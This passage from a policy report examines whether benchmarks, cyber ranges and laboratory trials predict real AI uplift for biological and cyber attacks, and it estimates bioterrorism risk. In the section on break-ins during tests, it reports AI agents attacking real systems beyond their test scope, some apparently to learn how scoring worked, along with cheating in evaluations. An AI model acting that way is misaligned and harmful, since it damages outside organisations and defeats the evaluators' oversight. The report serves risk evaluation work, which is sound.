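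The 18 features also omit some of the most important differences between tasks, since none directly records hands-on skill or the chance to fail and try again. Writing a protocol and carrying it out in the laboratory could therefore receive almost identical numbers, although the evidence so far suggests that AI helps much more with on-screen tasks than with laboratory work.

### How strong a correlation is enough?

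Vaccaro and colleagues give two different standards for a valid stand-in. In their main text, they say a stand-in should predict results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, meaning it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. In their appendix, they ask for a correlation of at least 0.25. For a single predictor, R² is roughly the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and an R² of 0.25 requires a correlation of about 0.5.

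The choice also changes how many studies researchers would need. They would need about 30 pairs of tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more than 120 pairs for a correlation of 0.25. Each pair requires measuring U on both tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks.

It is also unclear whether the correlation describes all the pairs of tasks together or each pair separately. The procedure calculates one correlation across all pairs, but the curve in the last step uses a separate validity for each pair. A single pair has only one U for each task, which gives one point, and a correlation needs several. To calculate a correlation for each pair, researchers would have to test several models, or several groups of people, on both tasks.

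Even if results on the stand-in and the target correlate perfectly, evaluators can't tell from the stand-in alone how large the effect on the target is. Suppose three models have U values of 1, 3 and 5 on the stand-in, and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the target. The correlation is 1, but the stand-in greatly exaggerates the effect for the second and third models. Evaluators could use it to rank the models, but not to decide whether any of them is dangerous.

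### Intermediate tasks

The third step of the procedure also requires something impossible, because nobody can measure uplift on a real attack. Evaluators can only check whether results on one safe task predict results on another, and then argue that the pattern extends to dangerous tasks. For example, they might test whether exam scores predict the quality of written protocols, and whether protocol quality predicts success with a harmless virus. They would still have to judge whether success with a harmless virus predicts success with a dangerous one, but that would be a smaller extrapolation than starting from exam scores.

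Even if each of these links holds, the first measure may not predict the last. If exam scores correlate at 0.5 with protocol quality, and protocol quality correlates at 0.5 with laboratory success, the correlation between exam scores and laboratory success could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If protocol quality is the only connection between them, it is 0.25. Researchers therefore need to compare the cheapest test directly with the most realistic safe one, ideally using the same people. The study by Zhang and colleagues and the Active Site trial can't provide this comparison, because they tested different people on different tasks.

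*ABC-Bench* offers a small example of a direct check, because o4-mini did the robot task both in a simulation and on a real robot. All three real attempts succeeded, a higher success rate than in the simulation. *ABC-Bench* suggests this was because the model didn't always check its own work in the simulation, while in the laboratory an assistant passed each error message back to it until the code ran.

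The simulation seems to have understated what the model could do with a little help. But three successes are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true success rate of only about 30%. The two tests also differed in both realism and the help available, so the result doesn't show how well a simulation predicts laboratory work under the same conditions.

A reader commenting on a post by SecureBio suggested another intermediate design. Experts would write a laboratory protocol with or without AI, and a trusted practitioner would then carry it out. Done with a harmless organism, this test would show whether AI improves plans in ways that matter in the laboratory, without the participants' manual skill affecting the result. It would miss any help that AI gives during the work, such as identifying a problem from a photograph.

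### Correlates of uplift

The AI models tested in a laboratory trial may be out of date by the time it ends, so SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are cheap benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate whether a vaccine protects people.

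Researchers would record how participants in a trial used AI and where it helped or misled them, then look for benchmark questions that test the same difficulties. Suppose one model led participants into a common error and another helped them avoid it. If the second model also does better on a benchmark question about that error, the question may be a useful correlate of the trial's results. If no benchmark includes such a question, the researchers can write one.

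The transcripts from the Active Site trial are a good starting point, because Rodriguez and colleagues found errors in them that newer models avoid. But a benchmark built on these errors could mislead, because a participant who receives the right DNA fragments may still fail at the next step.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version of the same idea, a regression that predicts U from benchmark scores:

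$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Each $BM$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is the change in U associated with one more point on that benchmark when the other scores stay the same. Researchers would estimate the $\beta$ values from past trials. A developer could then predict U for a minor new version from its scores alone, and would run trials with people only as spot checks or when the predicted U passed a limit set in advance.

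The main obstacle is having many benchmarks but very few trials. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen evaluation metrics. The only large laboratory trial to compare these results with is the Active Site trial, which gives only one value of U for a mixture of models.

An invented example shows why this matters. Two trials have measured U, and researchers want to predict it for a new model.

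| Model | Exam score | Agent test score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 50 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Second trial | 70 | 30 | 1.6 |
| New model | 75 | 90 | ? |

A straight line through the exam scores fits both trials perfectly, and so does one through the agent test scores. But the exam line predicts a U of 1.7 for the new model and the agent line 2.8, and the two trials can't show which benchmark to trust. With a dozen benchmarks, researchers could get almost any prediction they wanted from a line that fits both trials perfectly.

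More trials would help less if all the scores rise together. Kearns found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from many benchmark scores often measure little more than a model's size. A regression of U on benchmark scores could have the same fault. It might predict U well while developers keep making bigger and better general models, but fail for a small model trained specially in biology or a large one whose developer has removed dangerous knowledge.

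Kearns's method assumes that a model's size affects its ability, and that its ability affects its scores, which also contain some error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the earlier scaling-based method. Researchers could try a similar method for uplift, but they would still need enough trials to fit it.

### Regular trials

Righetti argues that benchmarks could help rule out danger as long as models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most benchmarks, so good evidence has to come from somewhere else. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, each testing several models together. The results would show how far to trust the benchmarks that developers run on every release between trials.

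He thinks it is harder to find people who can run such a trial than to find the money. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the Active Site trial. He estimates that one biology benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost $0.4 million to develop, and that another, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million, which is more than the trial cost.

The proposal assumes that a developer can respond if a trial turns out badly. A company that controls access to its model can tighten safeguards afterwards, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't tighten the safeguards, so it would have to run the trial before release.

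Two trials a year, each comparing two models with a group that had no AI, would add only four values of U to the calibration data each year. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten data points per predictor. By that standard, collecting enough data for a regression with one benchmark would take two and a half years, and for one with five benchmarks it would take more than twelve. Each value of U would also have a wide margin of error unless the trials were much larger than Active Site's.

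Once a trial has recruited its participants, adding another model is straightforward in practice, as Righetti notes, but dividing the same people among more models makes each estimate less precise. Regular trials are therefore more likely to detect a large change in uplift than to produce a reliable formula for predicting it. Detecting a large change would still be valuable, because developers would learn when their benchmarks had stopped giving a useful warning.

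### When a correlated measure misleads

Medicine has long experience with cheap measures that stand for important outcomes. Researchers call them surrogate endpoints. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do for a trial to rely on it. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, the surrogate has to be related to the outcome, and the surrogate has to capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. The last condition is the demanding one:

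$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate}, \text{treatment}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate})$$

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing whether the patient had the treatment should not help them predict the outcome any better.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a case in which a surrogate failed. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Researchers took patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed and randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Irregular heartbeats did correlate with death, but the drugs also had other effects on the heart that killed patients.

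Exam scores fail Prentice's last condition when AI is the treatment. Among people working without AI, those who do well on a virology exam are probably also better in the laboratory, because both depend on training. AI raises the score without the training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored higher on virology questions than expert virologists. If the score captured everything that matters for laboratory work, those novices would be at least as good at it as the virologists, which nobody would expect.

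Correlates of uplift compare models instead of people, but they can fail in the same way. Here, the treatment is replacing one model with another, and the condition is that two models with the same benchmark score help people equally. A developer could violate this condition by training a model on questions like those in the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it more useful.

It would be more dangerous if a model became more helpful without scoring higher. A question-and-answer benchmark would not detect if a new model were better at noticing that a beginner is confused, or at asking for a photograph at the right moment. It could also miss a change in how people use models, such as connecting them to laboratory robots, because people in the earlier trials used to calibrate it would have carried out the advice by hand.

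Trials can test whether a benchmark score reliably tracks uplift if researchers choose suitable models to compare. Comparing the newest model with a much weaker one will usually show that higher scores go with more uplift, but it can't show that the score captures the whole effect. A better test would compare two models with similar benchmark scores but different training or user tools. If people did clearly better with one of them, the benchmark would be missing something important, and developers should not take an unchanged score as evidence that uplift has stayed the same.

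## Do simulated cyber attacks predict attacks on real systems?

Simulated attacks have been a fairly good guide to what AI can do to real systems, but nobody has published evidence on how success rates in simulations translate to success rates on real networks. In 2026, models took over simulated company networks from start to finish for the first time. Models also broke into real organisations, so the ability exists outside simulations.

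Cybersecurity is the best field for checking whether results on a simulated task predict results on the real one. A simulated network can run the same operating systems and software as a real one, so a command that works on one will often work on the other. Owners can also permit tests on their real systems, and there is no equivalent test for a pathogen. Test results can also be compared with real intrusions, which happen constantly, whereas there have been very few biological attacks.

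### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, sorts its puzzles into four levels. Solving those at the highest level typically takes at least ten years' experience, and no model could solve one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI notes that even these puzzles test only specific skills in isolation.

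Other tests use flaws that researchers have already found in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI's US counterpart, found that the best models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, achieved it on none. The software is real, but an attacker would also have to find the flaw and a victim who had not fixed it. (Cybench, a set of contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws, serve as inputs to risk estimates discussed later.)

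Multi-step simulations, called cyber ranges, test these skills together. The model starts with access to a simulated network and must work through many machines to reach a final goal, planning as it goes.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' results on puzzles with their results in these simulations. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on puzzles, but in a simulation it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzles but only the older Opus 4.5 in the simulation. Both models therefore did worse in the simulation than their puzzle results would predict. AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because it has dozens of puzzles but only a few simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the skill for the next step or the ability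 to sustain a long plan.

Cheating can also make any of these scores wrong. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### AISI's 32-step simulation

In a simulation called "The Last Ones", AISI has models attack a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The table shows how often each of five models finished the attack. The last column gives the range of true success rates that fit each result, using a standard calculation based on the number of runs.

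| Model | Results published | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself because there were so few runs. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. But the later version probably was better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that the first version had not been able to finish, in 3 of 10 runs.

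The first version's average of 22 completed steps combines two very different outcomes. Its three successful runs completed 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. To estimate harm, one would need to know what an attacker gains by getting stuck at step 18, which might be anything from nothing to everything worth stealing, depending on the network.

AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly. If each run independently had a 30% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded.

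On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI says its simulation has no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also planted an attack route in it. From the April results, AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network.

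A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose they have the same chance, d, of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. A model that would always finish on an undefended network would then finish with probability

$$(1-d)^{32}$$

If defenders have the same independent chance of detecting each step of a 32-step attack, the whole attack goes undetected 72% of the time when that chance is 1%, 19% when it is 5%, and 3% when it is 10%. Real steps are not equally easy to detect, and a fast model might finish before anyone reacted. Still, the uncertainty about the chance of detection matters more than whether a model finishes 3 or 6 runs out of 10, and a simulation without defenders can't measure that chance.

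### A harder simulation

AISI answered part of this objection with a simulation called "Zero Energy", whose results it published in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network as that of a fictional research company, with automated protection on its machines, tighter control of administrators' access and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

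The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run. AISI spent five months building the simulation, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Scores on short challenges would not have predicted this difference between the models on Zero Energy. In September, the security company Irregular had tested two of the models on such challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success on network attacks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores were so close to the maximum that they couldn't show which model could keep going through a long task.

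The two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion, which means avoiding detection. An intruder needs this skill most when facing live defenders, but AISI's simulation did not test it because it had no security staff. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls its network hardened, so the two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened".

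AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human helper could all improve the result. But the models could do worse against real organisations, because some of the test conditions favoured them. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

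AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary users can't expect the same help. That protection may not last long. Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027.

Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His estimate therefore rests on both the simulation and the NCSC's experience of how organisations protect themselves. A simulation result can support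 a claim about the real world only when combined with this kind of information about real defences.

### Tests on real systems with permission

The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations used leading models to search public government code. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each. Some were critical, but the organisations already knew about others and had protections in place.

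The exercise shows that models can also find flaws in real software. The teams found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, a reminder that a hazard can exist for some time without causing harm.

It also gives a reason to doubt that the models that do best on their own in simulations are the ones that help skilled people most. The government teams found that, with a well-designed process, many leading and near-leading models were about equally good at scanning code. Yet models in this group differed greatly on The Last Ones. Both results can be true because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack and the government teams included human experts.

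The obvious next step is to have models attack a sample of real networks whose owners have agreed. Companies already hire people to attack their networks this way. Security staff would not know when the attack was coming, and researchers would randomly assign human testers to work with or without AI. The same models would also attempt the simulations. The results would show how success in the simulations relates to success on real networks, and how much AI helps a human attacker. AISI said in April that it planned to track how AI-assisted tests of this kind perform on real systems, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

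### Break-ins by models during tests

OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production database in the July 2026 break-in described earlier, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

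AISI also had an incident that month, when it ran seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to its technical report, as quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

These cases are the best evidence that the simulations measure something real, because similar models attacked outside systems during similar tests. OpenAI says that Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy, was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so breaking into a real company did not require that model. Failing a hard simulation is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless, since many real targets may be easier.

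But no human attacker was directing these models, so the cases provide no evidence about uplift. They don't give a success rate either, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed unnoticed. AISI's report is unusual in counting failures. Its 19 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 15% if the cases were independent attempts with the same chance of success, but they probably differed in target and difficulty.

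### Attacks by people using AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

Attacks on governments followed in autumn 2026. The European Commission confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that forced it to shut down several applications, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canada found intruders in its networks who appeared to be using AI tools, and also found a breach of its export-permit system. The UK's prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare department.

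The Canadian case shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution from an incident. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) notes that the government did not identify the attackers. It also said that many of the techniques and weaknesses were already well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them more quickly. The same attackers might have broken in without AI, but later. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports a similar point made in November by the head of the NCSC, that AI has not created new kinds of attack but lets people exploit long-tolerated weaknesses far faster and on a far larger scale.

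If he is right, a success rate per attempt misses much of AI's effect. Suppose a criminal group attacks 20 companies a month and breaks into 2 of them. With AI, it attacks 200 and breaks into 20. Its success rate is 10% in both cases, so the uplift ratio U is 1, but it has ten times as many victims. A simulation could help estimate this effect by measuring the time and cost of each attack. It can't show how many more attacks people would make, or how quickly defenders would use AI to fix the same weaknesses.

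Damage is even harder to infer. Canada's foreign ministry later said that its breach had affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. Those figures measure the breach's extent, but not what the attackers could do with the information or how much the breach harmed the victims. An equally successful intrusion at a hospital could have different consequences.

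### Why the evidence does not carry over to biology

A model can attack a computer network itself, because the attack consists of commands that it can write. In biology, a person has to obtain materials and turn the model's advice into physical work. AISI says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support given by researchers with doctorates. The Active Site trial, in which most novices with AI failed to complete the core laboratory tasks, is more relevant to whether people can turn a model's advice into laboratory work than any result on a simulated network.

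Retrying also takes much less time on a computer. It is usually clear within seconds or minutes whether a command has worked, and the median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra took less than a day. In the Active Site trial, each attempt at growing cells used up part of the participants' eight weeks. A model that often makes mistakes but detects them could therefore be dangerous in a network long before it is much use in a laboratory.

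The warning about puzzles probably applies to biology too, since a model could score well on short, separate tasks and still be unable to complete a long project. The success rates and speed of progress in simulated cyber attacks don't apply to biology. The two fields would become more alike if laboratories let models control robots, as in the *ABC-Bench* robot test.

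## How can measured uplift be turned into a yearly risk of biological attack?

Researchers can turn measured uplift into a yearly risk by combining it with estimates of other factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how far a disease would spread. The most detailed public calculation of this kind concerns lone attackers. If AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus, that change alone would raise the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.5%. Further assumptions, especially that more people would try if success became easier, bring the estimate to about 1%.

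### What a trial cannot supply

A laboratory trial can estimate how much more often people succeed with AI when they have materials, equipment and permission. It can't show how many people want to cause an epidemic, how often they try now, whether they could obtain the materials, how likely someone is to stop them, or how far an outbreak would spread. Expected harm depends on all of these:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = N \times t \times s \times f \times e \times D$$

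Here N is the number of people with enough training and money, t is the share of them who try in a given year, and s is the share of these attempters who would succeed in a laboratory. The factor f is the share of those successful in the laboratory who would also get the materials and avoid being stopped. Finally, e is the probability that a release causes an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

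Suppose there are 1 million such people and one in 10 million tries each year, which means one attempt every ten years. If 2% succeed in the laboratory, half of those get past the other obstacles, 20% of releases cause an epidemic and an epidemic kills a million people on average, the expected toll is

$$10^6 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10^6 = 200 \text{ deaths per year}$$

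All these numbers are illustrative. Doubling any of them doubles the result, so the input we know least about adds the most uncertainty to the result. Suppose a good trial has shown that the uplift ratio U is between 2 and 3, but the number of attempts could be anywhere from a tenth to ten times the number in the example. The table shows the extra deaths per year that AI would cause.

| Attempts per year | U = 2 | U = 3 |
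|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The estimate of yearly risk varies by a factor of two because of the remaining uncertainty about U, and by a factor of 100 because of the uncertainty about attempts. A bigger trial would reduce only the uncertainty about U.

### Righetti's six inputs

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this calculation for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. It covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are caused by individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to help them. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that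 don't spread between people, so he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

The table shows his central estimates for three groups of people who could afford the equipment.

| Input | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Degree in science or engineering | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (N) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would succeed in a laboratory (s) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
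| Would then overcome practical obstacles (f) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year (t) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

For all three groups, he gives a release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, with 2.5 million deaths if it does. (His summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as a success rate.)

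The estimates draw on historical cases, expert opinion and reference classes, which are sets of comparable, better-recorded events. To estimate the chance of laboratory success, Righetti relied mainly on experts, who disagreed strongly. An earlier panel of 12 put the chance at up to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. A larger survey implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for people with doctorates.

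Success also depends on persistence. He estimates from past terrorist plots and the survey that about a third of people who spend one month on such a project would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The survey's median respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. Most of the predicted successes therefore come from the few people who would continue for at least a year.

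He estimated the effect of practical obstacles from comparable cases. In a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who pursued biological agents acquired them. He based his upper limit on a study of 23 major heists, of which 18 succeeded. He then adjusted the rate upwards, because someone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably more capable than average. The Active Site trial supports this adjustment, since participants who did well at one task tended to do well at others. But his text gives the adjusted figure for graduates and other people as 50%, while his results tables use 26%. Using 50% in the tables would barely change today's risk but would nearly double the risk in his AI scenario.

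### How many people would try?

The evidence on intent is the weakest. Righetti cites a review of past cases that found about two graduates who might have pursued an epidemic virus if they had been able to. He converts this into 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Even if both judgements are right, a count of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of his estimate to 3.6 times his estimate.

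His second reference class is attempts to assassinate US presidents, which he puts at 32 in 400 million person-years (one person living for one year), or roughly 0.1 per million per year. The denominator looks far too small, because the US population accumulates 400 million person-years in less than two years. If the 32 attempts cover the period since 1945, the rate is closer to 0.002 per million, about 50 times lower. His estimate for graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the rates for his two reference classes, so correcting the assassination rate could lower that estimate considerably.

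Other evidence suggests the true rate could be higher. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it. In the survey, estimates of intent to cause an epidemic reached 100 per million. Righetti thought some of these estimates were unreasonably high and treated the survey as an upper limit.

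He based the 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic largely on private conversations with experts. Readers can't check it properly because he withholds most of the details, which could help an attacker. The number of deaths is easier to check because he based it on records of natural epidemics.

Multiplying the inputs for each group and adding the results gives a 0.16% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's published figure of 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) comes from simulations that draw each input at random from a range. People with doctorates account for about three quarters of today's risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1.

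### The ten-point scenario

Righetti then imagines that two trials have found large effects. In one, AI raises the share of graduates who can produce an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. Before any new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises to 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

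The second trial doesn't change any number in the calculation. Righetti assumes that AI would help with planning, but that the people who reached that stage would be less able on average, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

He changes several inputs that neither trial would measure. He doubles laboratory success among people with doctorates and raises it tenfold among people without a science degree. He also doubles the share of graduates and other people who would try, because an easier project might attract more of them. The table adds these changes one at a time, using his central estimates.

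| Change | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The rate for people with doctorates rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| The rate for other people rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The last change, the doubling of intent, adds the most, but only because it comes after AI has greatly increased the number of capable people. With today's success rates, the same doubling would raise the risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Righetti argues that ignoring such interactions could greatly understate the danger. That is true if people become more likely to try as they become more capable, but the doubling is a guess, and about 40% of the final probability depends on it.

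In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The probability of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but the estimated deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Most of this increase comes from assuming that an epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. A trial that measured only laboratory success would not detect this difference in deaths per epidemic.

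### How many deaths does the calculation imply?

In the ten-point scenario, Righetti's estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His abstract rounds the new probability to 1.0%, so the implied number of deaths per epidemic is

$$\frac{14{,}000 - 2{,}000}{0.010 - 0.0015} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}$$

This is well below the 2.5 million he states as an input, probably because his central results are medians from the simulations, whereas 2.5 million is close to an average. He gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an epidemic. If the deaths follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a few very large values, that range gives a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million.

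The difference matters because expected deaths are by definition an average, and much of that average comes from the small chance of an enormous epidemic. If the simulated yearly totals are also roughly log-normal, their averages are about four times the published figures, or around 8,000 deaths a year today and 57,000 in the scenario. A government comparing the cost of safeguards with the lives they might save would normally want the averages.

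GovAI's web page summarising the work, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives different results from the full report. On the web page, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the page equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. The full report gives 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion. The web page is undated and the full report gives only the year, so their dates don't show which is newer.

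The full report is better to cite because it shows the calculation. The web page may summarise an earlier draft. The page's two probabilities match the median estimates of the 11 people who reviewed the calculation, although it presents them as Righetti's own conclusion. The difference between the versions is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

### Is a ten-point gain realistic?

The Active Site trial's 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks ran from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. If that trial had measured what Righetti's scenario describes, it would have ruled out a ten-point gain for mid-2025 models.

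But the tasks differed. Active Site's participants had eight weeks to complete separate tasks involving a harmless virus. Under Righetti's threshold, a graduate must complete one continuous procedure that ends with a live influenza virus within three months. Even without AI, 6.6% of Active Site's novices completed the core tasks. That is about eight times the share of graduates that the median respondent in Righetti's survey expected to succeed with influenza in three months. Either the trial's tasks were much easier or the forecast was too pessimistic.

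Because the starting rates differ so much, the estimated risk depends on whether one adds the trial's result in percentage points or multiplies by U. Adding the trial's upper limit of 6.9 points to Righetti's 1% success rate for graduates gives 7.9%, which makes the yearly risk of an epidemic 0.38%. Multiplying the 1% by U's upper limit of 2.62 gives 2.6% and a yearly risk of 0.21%. The lower limit can't be added in points because it would make the success rate negative.

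Using any three-month trial in the calculation raises a similar problem. Righetti's laboratory success rate covers everyone who puts in at least a month, and he expects only about a third of them to last three months. Trial participants are much more likely to stay. At Active Site, 128 of 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A ten-point gain among people who stay might therefore mean only about a three-point gain among attackers, which would raise the yearly risk to 0.26%. The gain would be larger if AI also helped people succeed before they gave up, or persuaded them to continue.

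### Asking experts for the final probability

Another approach is to skip the multiplication and ask experts to estimate the risk directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. This is the larger survey that Righetti used for his inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results.

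The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants then considered 13 possible advances in AI. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus.

The median expert estimated that strong safeguards would bring the risk in this second case back down to 0.4%. Developers would have to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and DNA suppliers would have to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove almost 90% of the increase in risk without making anyone less skilled.

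Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the risk for 2028 had risen to 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about a similar outbreak some months later, the median estimate was again 0.3%.

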